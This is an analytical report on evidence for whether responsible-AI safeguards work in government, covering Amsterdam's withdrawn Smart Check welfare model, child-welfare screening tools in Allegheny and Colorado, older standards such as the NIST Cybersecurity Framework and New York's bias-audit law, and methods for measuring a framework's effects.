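Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check in 2019. Until then, caseworkers read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

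Amsterdam wanted the model to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

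Outsiders know an unusual amount about what happened next because the city gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documentation on request. It could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind that the newsroom knows of. The journalists still had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

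For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic of an application, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

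The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. The model was therefore learning partly from any biases of past investigators, and from people quite unlike ordinary applicants.

**A definition of fairness.** Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version of the model:

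| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of honest applicants wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

"Honest" here means that the application did not need investigation. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes.

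The city decided to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is a reasonable aim, but equalising that share can still leave honest applicants in one group more likely to be flagged than those in another. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data were honest, against about 40% of the others. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have met the city's definition of fairness, but an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of a wrong flag and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance.

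When the groups differ in this way, an agency can't usually satisfy every definition of bias at once, but it can often improve on several. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants could have narrowed the gap on the first three measures, though it would probably have widened the gap on the fourth. Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in arguing that, when groups differ like this, reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

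To test its first model for bias, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

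The city tested its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. Their biases were the opposite of the model's, and they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training, a method called reweighting. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the rest. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This weakened the association the model learned between the characteristics of non-Western applicants and errors.

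The developers corrected the model only for bias by nationality. On the test data, Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the bias against men remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants widened. The city had not checked for bias against parents, which Lighthouse Reports found later.

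**Assessments and outside advice.** The city carried out a data protection assessment and the Dutch human rights assessment for algorithms, and drew on the Court of Audit's requirements. It listed the model in the national Algorithm Register before the pilot. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, describes three stages of human review. One employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and someone in a different department would decide on the benefit. Staff had training and written instructions meant to keep them from trusting the model too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

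City staff first presented the project to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the Council advised the city to stop, because the experiment affected fundamental rights and only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the Participation Council was also worried about the lack of democratic control. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

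Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that even if the reweighting removed the bias against migrants as a whole, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. He said such biases would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from spring to summer 2023. The model scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 (26%). Applicants could opt out, but none did. Staff then used a checklist to decide whether each flagged application needed a closer look. If about 3% of all applications (around 47) were fraudulent, most of the flagged ones were not. But the model was also meant to detect innocent mistakes, which are more common.

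Smart Check's biases reappeared in the opposite direction. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality once the model was used on ordinary applicants. That does not easily explain the change for women, since nobody had reweighted for gender.

Some of the change may have been chance. If about half of the 408 flags were wrong, and men and women applied in equal numbers, a difference of 22% would appear roughly one time in eight even if the model treated them identically. This fits the city's conclusion that the bias analysis was inconclusive. A larger pilot could have settled the question, but it would have exposed more people to a model that might be discriminating against them.

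The city and the journalists disagree more sharply about how well the model performed. The journalists reported that it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was barely better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. The city reports on its research site that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives.

Both accounts could be correct if the city was referring to the share of flags that were wrong. Suppose caseworkers investigate 100 people and find nothing in 52 cases, while the model flags 200 people and investigations find nothing in 100 cases. The share of needless investigations has fallen from 52% to 50%, but 48 more people have been investigated needlessly, which matters more to applicants.

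Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which is plausible because the model was trained on data where over half of the cases deserved investigation. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but showing that the model was then better than caseworkers would have been harder because the pilot lacked a good comparison group. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications in parallel, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two directly during the pilot.

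The project manager, Paul de Koning, and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. De Zwart recommended stopping. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

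The national register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. It still states that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally, and does not mention what happened in the pilot.

### Whether Amsterdam's safeguards worked

Critics can fairly argue that the safeguards failed. The city took nearly every step that a responsible AI framework recommends and still assessed real applicants with a model it could not show to be fair. The tests before launch were misleading, since reweighting appeared to have largely corrected the bias. Deloitte and the city's privacy bodies approved a system that did not work as intended. The Participation Council opposed it but had no power to stop it. De Zwart thinks the exercise made the city more confident in something it should never have attempted.

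On a favourable reading, the testing served its purpose by finding a bad system. The model processed about 1,600 people, rather than everyone who applied for welfare in the city over many years. The reason for the withdrawal is also on record, unlike the reasons for most of the retirements in the US federal inventory. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its own welfare model for discrimination against vulnerable groups, and it suspended the model only after an outside investigation.

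The favourable reading seems closer to the truth, but it applies to only some of the safeguards. A short pilot that measured the results, and an official who was willing to act on them, protected applicants. The explainable model, the reweighting and the expert approvals did not produce a fair system. Amsterdam is a rare case in which a framework's outputs visibly changed a decision.

It is less clear that ending Smart Check made applicants better off. The system seems to have led to more investigations with little gain in accuracy, so its effect was probably small and possibly harmful. But when it ended, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to them was also a choice. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed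 it several times. The framework required the city to test the model thoroughly, but did not require it to act on the caseworker bias that the same tests revealed.

The framework's effect is harder to estimate. Without safeguards, Amsterdam might have launched the first model, with its much stronger bias against people with a non-Western nationality, in which case the safeguards prevented a good deal of harm. But the childcare benefits scandal might have made officials nervous enough to test or drop the model even without a framework. Groot Wassink said that he would have found an obviously biased algorithm very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. A city whose politicians cared less might have collected the same results and continued with the model.

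### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child protection agencies have produced better evidence about results. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, the tool uses past records to estimate how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. Hotline workers see the score and decide with their supervisors whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending an investigator to visit.

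The county commissioned an ethical analysis from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill before deployment and an independent evaluation afterwards, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). Few agencies have done both. Other researchers have since studied the tool using the county's data.

The studies' results on race appear to conflict. Grimon and Mills (2025), who ran a trial of a similar tool, report in *Better Together* that both Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024) found smaller racial disparities in the agency's interventions once workers had the tool. However, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the tool on its own would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers did. After the county sent the same team updated data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis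 in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and reached the same main conclusion.

The studies differ mostly because they made different comparisons. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, and later Rittenhouse and colleagues, essentially compared decisions before and after the tool arrived. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the tool with a hypothetical agency that simply obeyed it. With invented numbers for the share of reported families that the agency investigates, all of them can be right:

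| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| The tool alone | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Workers using the tool | 48% | 41% | 7 points |

Here the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7 after the county adopts the tool, even though the tool alone would have widened it to 18. Judging whether the county should have adopted the tool requires comparing the first and third rows, while judging whether it should let the tool decide automatically requires comparing the second and third. The studies also looked at different stages, and a gap in who gets investigated can change differently from a gap in what the agency does after investigating.

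The before-and-after differences may partly reflect other changes at the agency around 2016. The tool never made the decisions alone, so the researchers calculated what its results would have been, and those results depend on which scores they assume would trigger an investigation.

Evidence on accuracy is weaker than evidence on disparities. Grimon and Mills describe the before-and-after findings on children's welfare as less clear. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct decision, because the tool predicts removals and the agency itself decides which children to remove. If the agency had been too quick to take children from Black families in the past, a tool that predicted removals perfectly would reproduce that mistake and look accurate.

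The evidence on workers' overrides is more encouraging. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, although they could not see the correct score. They apparently noticed that the score did not fit the file. The study also found no sign that overrides differed by race in a way that would compound earlier injustice, a pattern researchers had observed in other fields.

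These workers did better than many participants in laboratory tests of oversight, probably because they heard the caller's allegations, while the tool relied on past records.

For Allegheny, there is moderate evidence that the system reduced racial disparities and some evidence that one safeguard, human discretion, prevented larger ones. There is almost no evidence about the rest of the framework. The ethical analysis may have led the county to design the tool more carefully, but none of these studies compares the tool with one designed without that analysis. The independent evaluation came after deployment, so it could have affected families only if the county made changes in response.

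### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills have the strongest evidence so far that a public-sector algorithm improved people's lives. They ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in a Colorado county whose tool resembles Allegheny's and comes from some of the same developers. It worked as follows:

1. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of possible abuse or neglect. They could investigate only about 30% of them.
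2. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20. For the others, it had only its usual information.
3. Consulting the score was voluntary, and the team always made the decision. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.
4. The researchers linked the families to hospital records from across the state, to see which children later came to harm.

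Using hospital injuries as the outcome avoids the problem with accuracy in Allegheny, because a child protection agency does not decide which children are injured. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm improved by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average effect that was concentrated among the 1% of children who suffered most. The agency carried out no more investigations overall, but it investigated children who were in danger more often and those who were not less often.

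Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but none of these changes was statistically significant by the usual standard. Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Teams with the tool investigated significantly fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable rise in harm.

Surprisingly, the teams got these results without investigating more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills analysed the meeting notes and suggest that the tool saved workers from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the agency had obeyed the tool, and concluded that workers using it did better on both safety and fairness than the tool would have done alone.

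The trial covered one county, and the tool's developers lead the wider research programme it belongs to. But Grimon and Mills registered their plan in advance, and random assignment makes it unlikely that another change at the agency explains the results. Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) ran a similar trial in another agency and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in how often teams investigated. The pandemic disrupted that trial, and it was too small to show whether children were safer.

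The trial provides much stronger evidence about the effects of the tool than about the effects of the safeguards. People made the decisions for every family in both groups, because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical. The conclusion that people improved on the algorithm therefore rests on the researchers' estimates rather than random assignment. Voluntary use and group discussion may also have been important. Grimon and Mills found that the tool did more for equity in larger teams, but they did not assign team sizes at random.

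The Colorado result also suggests that withdrawing a tool may not always be a success for responsible AI. Oregon dropped its child-welfare screening tool in 2022, amid worries about racial bias. If that tool would have worked as well as Colorado's, dropping it left some children in danger whom a better-informed team might have reached. Amsterdam, by contrast, measured its model in use before stopping and found little benefit.

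## Evidence from older standards and from audit rules for employers

Most AI frameworks are too new to have a long record, but organisations have used similar instruments, such as voluntary security guidance, privacy assessments and certified safety standards, for a decade or more. New York City has also required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. None of these closely matches a government AI framework, but together they give some idea of when required procedures change what happens to people.

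### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The closest precedent is the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST published in February 2014. Like the AI RMF, it is voluntary for companies and is organized around functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and profiles. Nine federal agencies lead the protection of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as water, banking and energy. A national plan directed these agencies to measure whether risk management was working.

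GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that four years after NIST's framework came out, none of the nine agencies had measured how widely their sectors used it. GAO's 2020 report of the same title found that two had a method for doing so by November 2019. NIST could count more than half a million downloads, but many people download a document and never use it.

GAO also asked 12 organisations that used the framework how much it had helped. Four reported great improvement, six reported some and two reported little. "Great" meant benefits, such as extra funding or reduced risk, that the organisation would not have had without the framework, while "some" covered benefits it could have achieved anyway. On that reading, only four of the 12 credited the framework with benefits they would not otherwise have had. One of the four had won larger security budgets because the framework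 gave its staff a common language for discussing them. One of the six that reported some improvement said it would otherwise have used another framework. GAO drew the 12 from lists of users supplied by industry bodies, so the results probably overstate the framework's benefits.

Seven of the 12 said it was hard to determine the framework's direct impact. Officials at the Department of Energy explained that companies in their sector take part in many security initiatives at once and cannot attribute an improvement to any one of them. An agency that follows the AI RMF, OMB's rules and its own policy would have the same difficulty.

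GAO's follow-up report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), found that lead agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three of the 16 sectors, and that those for 11 sectors could not identify any improvements. The best figures came from 146 water utilities, which reported carrying out 38% of the framework's activities at the first of three Environmental Protection Agency assessments and 50% at the last. But these utilities had asked for technical help, which may explain much of the increase, and the figures count security practices, not successful attacks.

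GAO has since closed eight of its nine recommendations from 2018 and eight of the ten from 2020. It can close a recommendation once an agency has made a serious attempt, even if the agency did not get the information it sought. The Department of Agriculture, for example, sent questions to food and farming businesses, which were unwilling to share the information. In January 2025 the department concluded that both adoption and improvement were unknown, and GAO marked the recommendations as implemented.

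Homeland Security came closest to measuring an outcome. It scans the networks of organisations that enrol in a standalone service, and the average number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit fell between April 2022 and June 2023. Scans are better evidence than questionnaires, but these organisations may fix the flaws whether or not they use NIST's framework, and GAO's summary gives no comparison group.

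Agencies know even less about whether organisations follow NIST's advice on ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The FBI counted 870 victims in critical infrastructure in 2022, yet GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) found that the use of NIST's recommended practices was "largely unknown" in the four sectors it examined. The Department of Transportation disagreed with a recommendation to measure their use, arguing that the result would be a snapshot based on voluntary answers that nobody could verify. GAO replied that a snapshot would at least provide a baseline, which seems right because the department can't detect later changes without one.

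### What happened when the framework became compulsory

In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the Cybersecurity Framework, so there is also evidence of how it works as a binding requirement. According to GAO, a year later OMB and Homeland Security judged 71 of 96 agencies to be at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework.

Inspectors general rate agencies' security programmes every year. *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), by the inspectors general's joint council, CIGIE, found that practices matured in four of the framework's five functions over those years, but the share of agencies with an effective programme stayed at about 60%. The large civilian agencies did worse. GAO reported that seven of the 23 had effective programmes in fiscal year 2020, and its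 *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) shows that eight did in 2022.

These results don't prove that the order failed. An agency can improve a good deal and remain below the pass mark, and attackers were improving too. GAO also found that unclear guidance had made the inspectors' ratings imprecise. Since every agency had to use the framework, there was no similar group without it for comparison. Still, the record suggests that even with a presidential order and annual outside ratings, better procedures may take many years to produce an effective programme.

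### Privacy impact assessments

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to assess privacy effects when they develop or buy technology that handles personal information. In 2008 two legal scholars compared how the State Department and Homeland Security carried out these assessments. Both departments wanted to put radio chips in travel documents, but Homeland Security gave privacy much more attention.

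The scholars argued that a procedural requirement is weak unless someone inside the agency has the skill and standing to use it. Homeland Security had a chief privacy officer, a post Congress had created, and privacy specialists within the programme. They could raise problems while engineers were still designing the system. The State Department had to complete the same form but had no comparable team.

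This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases. Homeland Security was a new department under unusual public scrutiny, which might have made it more careful anyway. The comparison also covers only how officials made decisions, not whether fewer travellers had their data exposed.

EPIC (2024), a privacy campaign group, told OMB that it had found numerous cases over the previous decade in which Homeland Security, the FBI and other agencies had failed to complete required assessments. SC Magazine reported that several agencies, including the State Department, had not built privacy into their risk management nearly five years after NIST explained how. Expert staff may therefore improve the assessments they work on without ensuring that the rest of a large department completes its own.

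### A safety standard with an injury count

OHSAS 18001 is a standard for managing health and safety at work. It requires processes, as an AI framework does, and does not set a maximum number of injuries. But an outside body certifies that a workplace follows it, and employers record injuries whether or not they are certified.

As with voluntary AI frameworks, organisations that adopt the standard may already have been more careful. To allow for this, researchers match each certified workplace with uncertified ones that looked similar before certification, for example in industry, size and past injuries, and compare what happens afterwards.

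In an invented example, certified workplaces averaged five injuries a year before certification and four afterwards, while uncertified workplaces averaged eight throughout. If the uncertified workplaces that also started at five stayed at five, 20% is a better estimate of how much certification reduces injuries than the 50% found by comparing four with eight.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, made this kind of comparison for US workplaces, using certifiers' records and government injury data. Certified workplaces had 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than their matches, according to a summary by Bureau Veritas, a company that sells certification. Safer workplaces were also much more likely to adopt such a system. Each additional injury or illness case lowered a workplace's chance of adopting one over the next two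 years by 21%, so a workplace with five cases would be about half as likely to adopt one as a workplace with two.

Matching controls only for differences that researchers can measure. Suppose a company hires a good safety manager who buys better equipment and also applies for the certificate. Researchers could not detect her arrival from the company's past injury record, so they would attribute the effects of her work to the standard.

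The benefit may not appear everywhere. Among 5,147 Spanish firms, certification was only loosely related to accident rates. But certification was more common in dangerous industries, the opposite of the selection in the American data, so simply comparing certified and uncertified Spanish firms could make the standard look less effective than it is.

The American result is nevertheless the best evidence here that a procedural standard can reduce harm, not just produce paperwork.

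### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies directly to algorithms, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. That is below 0.8, the rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination law for investigating further. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool unless another law prevented it.

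For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similarly low count, 19 published audits in the first six months.

These figures do not give a compliance rate, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The 18 reports would mean 45% compliance if 40 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but 6% if 300 did. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". OMB's "principal basis" test creates a similar problem, although federal agencies must list many of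 the uses they exempt.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This might mean that the tools were fair, or equally that employers with worse results kept them private or decided that the law did not apply to them. Employers had a reason to avoid publishing poor results, which could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The researchers concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor.

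Enforcement was weak as well. The state comptroller audited the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached it. It had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office.

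The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Ordering the study before the audit law took effect would have been more useful, because researchers could have recorded how employers were hiring beforehand.

### Which conditions went with effects

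| | Outside check | Expert staff | Enforcement | Countable harm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework, companies | Not required | Varies | None | Attacks, but many go unreported | More practices in some sectors; effect on attacks unknown |
| Cybersecurity Framework, federal agencies | Annual ratings | Varies | Presidential order | Security incidents | Practices matured; share of effective programmes flat |
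| Privacy impact assessments | Limited | Strong in one department studied | Weak | Rarely measured | More attention to privacy in that department |
| OHSAS 18001 | Certification | Varies | Certifier can refuse a certificate | Injuries | 20% fewer injuries in a US comparison; weak link in Spain |
| Local Law 144 | Auditor, if the employer considers its tool covered | Available to the city but not consulted | Fines, with few checks | Differences in selection rates | Unknown |
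| OMB's rules for high-impact AI | Occasional audits | Often short | Duty to stop non-compliant uses, with no visible penalties | Wrong decisions, but agencies rarely report them | Mostly changes in records |

Five older cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Outside checking seems to help, but New York had independent auditors and still saw few visible results. One difference is that a safety certifier can refuse a certificate, while a bias auditor only reports a number. Companies may also want a safety certificate to show customers, whereas publishing a bias audit mostly exposes an employer to legal risk.

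Whether a harm can be counted probably matters more for detecting a standard's effect than for producing it. NIST's security framework may have prevented many attacks that nobody can count. The lack of evidence about that framework's effect is therefore a weak reason to think that the AI RMF does nothing, but it is a good reason to doubt that evidence about the AI RMF will appear unless someone plans to collect it.

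Government AI frameworks meet few of these conditions. OMB's rules are binding, but no outside body certifies that an agency follows them or rates every agency's AI programme each year. Chief AI officers have a formal role much like that of Homeland Security's privacy officer, though some agencies lack the specialists to support them. In principle, agencies could often count the harm. A benefits agency could count the payments it wrongly stopped, as a factory counts injuries, but OMB does not ask for that number.

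Even a certified AI standard might achieve less in government than OHSAS 18001 did in American workplaces. Injuries cost an employer money through lost working days and insurance, so it has more reason to make the standard work than a benefits agency whose mistakes mostly harm claimants.

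## How the effect of a framework could be measured

Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, concluded in a January 2026 report for NIST that there is no formal or shared method for measuring whether AI standards achieve their goals. She found very little earlier work on the effects of standards of any kind. One reason is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal. Lane proposes borrowing methods that evaluators already use for social programmes and medicine. Her report is about standards, but the same methods would suit a framework such as the AI RMF.

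### Lane's chain of measures

Lane divides the life of a standard into five stages, each of which an evaluator can measure:

1. Inputs, such as experts' time, earlier research and comments from the people a standard will affect.
2. Activities, which are the steps a standards body takes to draft and agree the text.
3. Outputs, meaning the published standards.
4. Outcomes, chiefly whether organisations adopt the standard.
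5. Goals, including faster innovation, lower costs and trustworthy AI.

The evaluator collects data at each stage, for organisations with the standard and for a comparison group, ideally starting before the standard takes effect. If the goals are not met, she can see at which stage the process failed.

Lane's main outcome is adoption, which comes too early in the chain of outcomes for a study of government frameworks. Lane accepts that final goals matter more, but notes that evaluators often settle for early outcomes because the goals take so long to reach. Investments in agricultural research, for example, most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off. A benefits agency has less need to rely on early outcomes, because it can check within months whether it wrongly stopped someone's payment.

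Lane's running example is software that works out which records in different files belong to the same person. Comparing two files of 100 people by hand takes 10,000 comparisons, and two files of a million people would take a trillion, so agencies increasingly use AI. If the software confuses two people with similar names, an agency might refuse one of them a benefit because of the other's earnings. Lane suggests that a standard for measuring errors in training data could eventually reduce the number of people wrongly denied services. An evaluator could count the agencies that adopted the standard, the records they matched wrongly and the people they wrongly turned away, though the last number, which is the most useful, is probably the hardest to obtain.

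Organisations that adopt a voluntary standard may differ from the rest, so Lane recommends comparing how much each group changed as well as where each ended up. She also points out that the comparison group may follow a different standard rather than none. This is likely for the AI RMF, since an agency that ignored it might well follow the GAO's practices or its own policy.

Lane says randomised trials can be extremely expensive, while studies that use existing data can be quite cheap. For scale, she cites a federal task force that wanted to spend $5 million a year on an outside evaluation of a proposed national AI research resource. The resource would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, so the evaluation would have taken a little over 1% of the budget. She recommends a feasibility study first, because sometimes there are too few cases, or too many other changes at once, for any evaluation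 to work.

NIST asked for public comments on its report and planned an online event about it, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*.

### Whether agencies already have the authority

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that US law already gives agencies the authority to keep evaluating AI after they deploy it. They start with a law school that nearly signed a contract for a generative AI product with a clause forbidding any "test or review" of it. A federal agency would have had several reasons to refuse:

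- The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals, measure results and compare the two.
- The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of their most significant programmes. OMB's guidance on the Act favours randomised trials and similar designs for measuring impact.
- Federal purchasing rules let agencies demand prototypes, tests and continuing evidence of quality from vendors.

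These laws matter because the usual ways of checking AI (benchmarks, adversarial testing, impact assessments and audits) lack a control group, so they cannot show what a system caused. For example, a benchmark can show that software identifies a disease accurately, but not that patients get fewer wrong diagnoses once a hospital uses it.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) adds a constitutional argument. When courts decide what procedures an agency must follow before it takes away a benefit, they weigh the risk of a mistake. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't say what that risk is. But the article concedes that courts are generally reluctant to order evaluations under the main statute on agency procedure, so it is easier to argue that agencies may evaluate their AI than that anyone can force them to.

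Agencies have made little use of this authority. Homeland Security reported 26 rights-impacting uses of AI in 2024, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. Its border agency reported beating every target for a system that picks out risky travellers and cargo. The measures included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not accuracy or false positives.

Ho and colleagues identify a lack of independence and resources as the main obstacles to evaluation. Agencies that grade themselves tend to choose targets they can meet. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. The commission behind the Evidence Act recommended letting agencies set aside a small share of programme budgets for evaluation, but Congress declined.

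The proposals include a nonprofit modelled on MDRC, which was founded in the 1970s to run trials of social programmes, and a fund, financed by foundations, to cover the early costs. Agencies would by default treat high-impact AI as significant enough to study under the Evidence Act, and could borrow academics to design the studies. In contracts for AI that affects rights or safety, Congress and OMB would bar enforcement of clauses that forbid testing.

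The presumption would be the simplest change, but it would produce mostly plans unless agencies also had people to carry them out. An evaluator outside government seems safer than one inside it. The General Services Administration's evaluation office completed more than 120 studies from 2015 onwards, and it no longer exists. An outside evaluator would still need agencies' permission to see their data.

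The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises departments to plan the evaluation as early as possible. It also favours randomised trials of new AI products, according to Global Government Forum's *New guidance issued to help UK government departments evaluate AI’s impact*. Evaluators could use similar trials to study safeguards.

### Random order, office by office

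Suppose a benefits agency has 40 offices and wants a senior caseworker to check every fraud flag before anyone stops a payment. It can't train everyone at once, so it randomly picks ten offices to start in January, ten in April, ten in July and ten in October. In each quarter until October, the evaluator compares wrongful decisions in the offices that have started with those in the offices still waiting. The random order makes the two groups comparable, and a recession or a new benefits law would affect both. The random order is also easier to defend because every office eventually gets the safeguard.

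The main threat is that managers talk to one another, and some in the waiting offices may start checking flags early. If the safeguard reduces wrongful decisions from 5% to 4%, but half of the waiting offices have informally adopted it, the difference between the groups shrinks to half a percentage point, and the evaluator would need nearly four times as many cases to detect it.

A trial in Colorado shows why it is worth having a comparison group that starts later. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested software that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment claims. Eight state employees worked on past claims, with the software in some weeks and without it in others. Reviewers compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the software's own drafts to the agency's original questions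 in 54% of comparisons, and the originals in 31%. All eight employees said the software was useful.

Employees working without the software also did better than the originals, by 56% to 26%, and those who had the software did no better overall than those who did not. Without this second group, the study would probably have recommended buying the software. The participants may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual or taken more care because they were in a trial. An agency that heavily publicises a new framework could see a similar improvement that has little to do with the framework.

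### Before and after a deadline

An evaluator who can't control who gets a safeguard might use a legal deadline, such as the April 2026 deadline for US high-impact AI. She would compare how much the number of wrongful decisions changed after the deadline for systems the rules covered and for systems they didn't.

Comparing the change in covered systems with the change in uncovered ones isolates the effect of the rules only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful, because covered systems do different work. Suppose the error rate of covered systems was 8% three years before the deadline, 7% two years before, 6% one year before and 5% the year after, while the rate for uncovered systems stayed at 3%. Someone comparing only the last two years would conclude that the rules reduced the error rate by one percentage point. But it was already falling by a point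 a year, so the rules may have had no effect.

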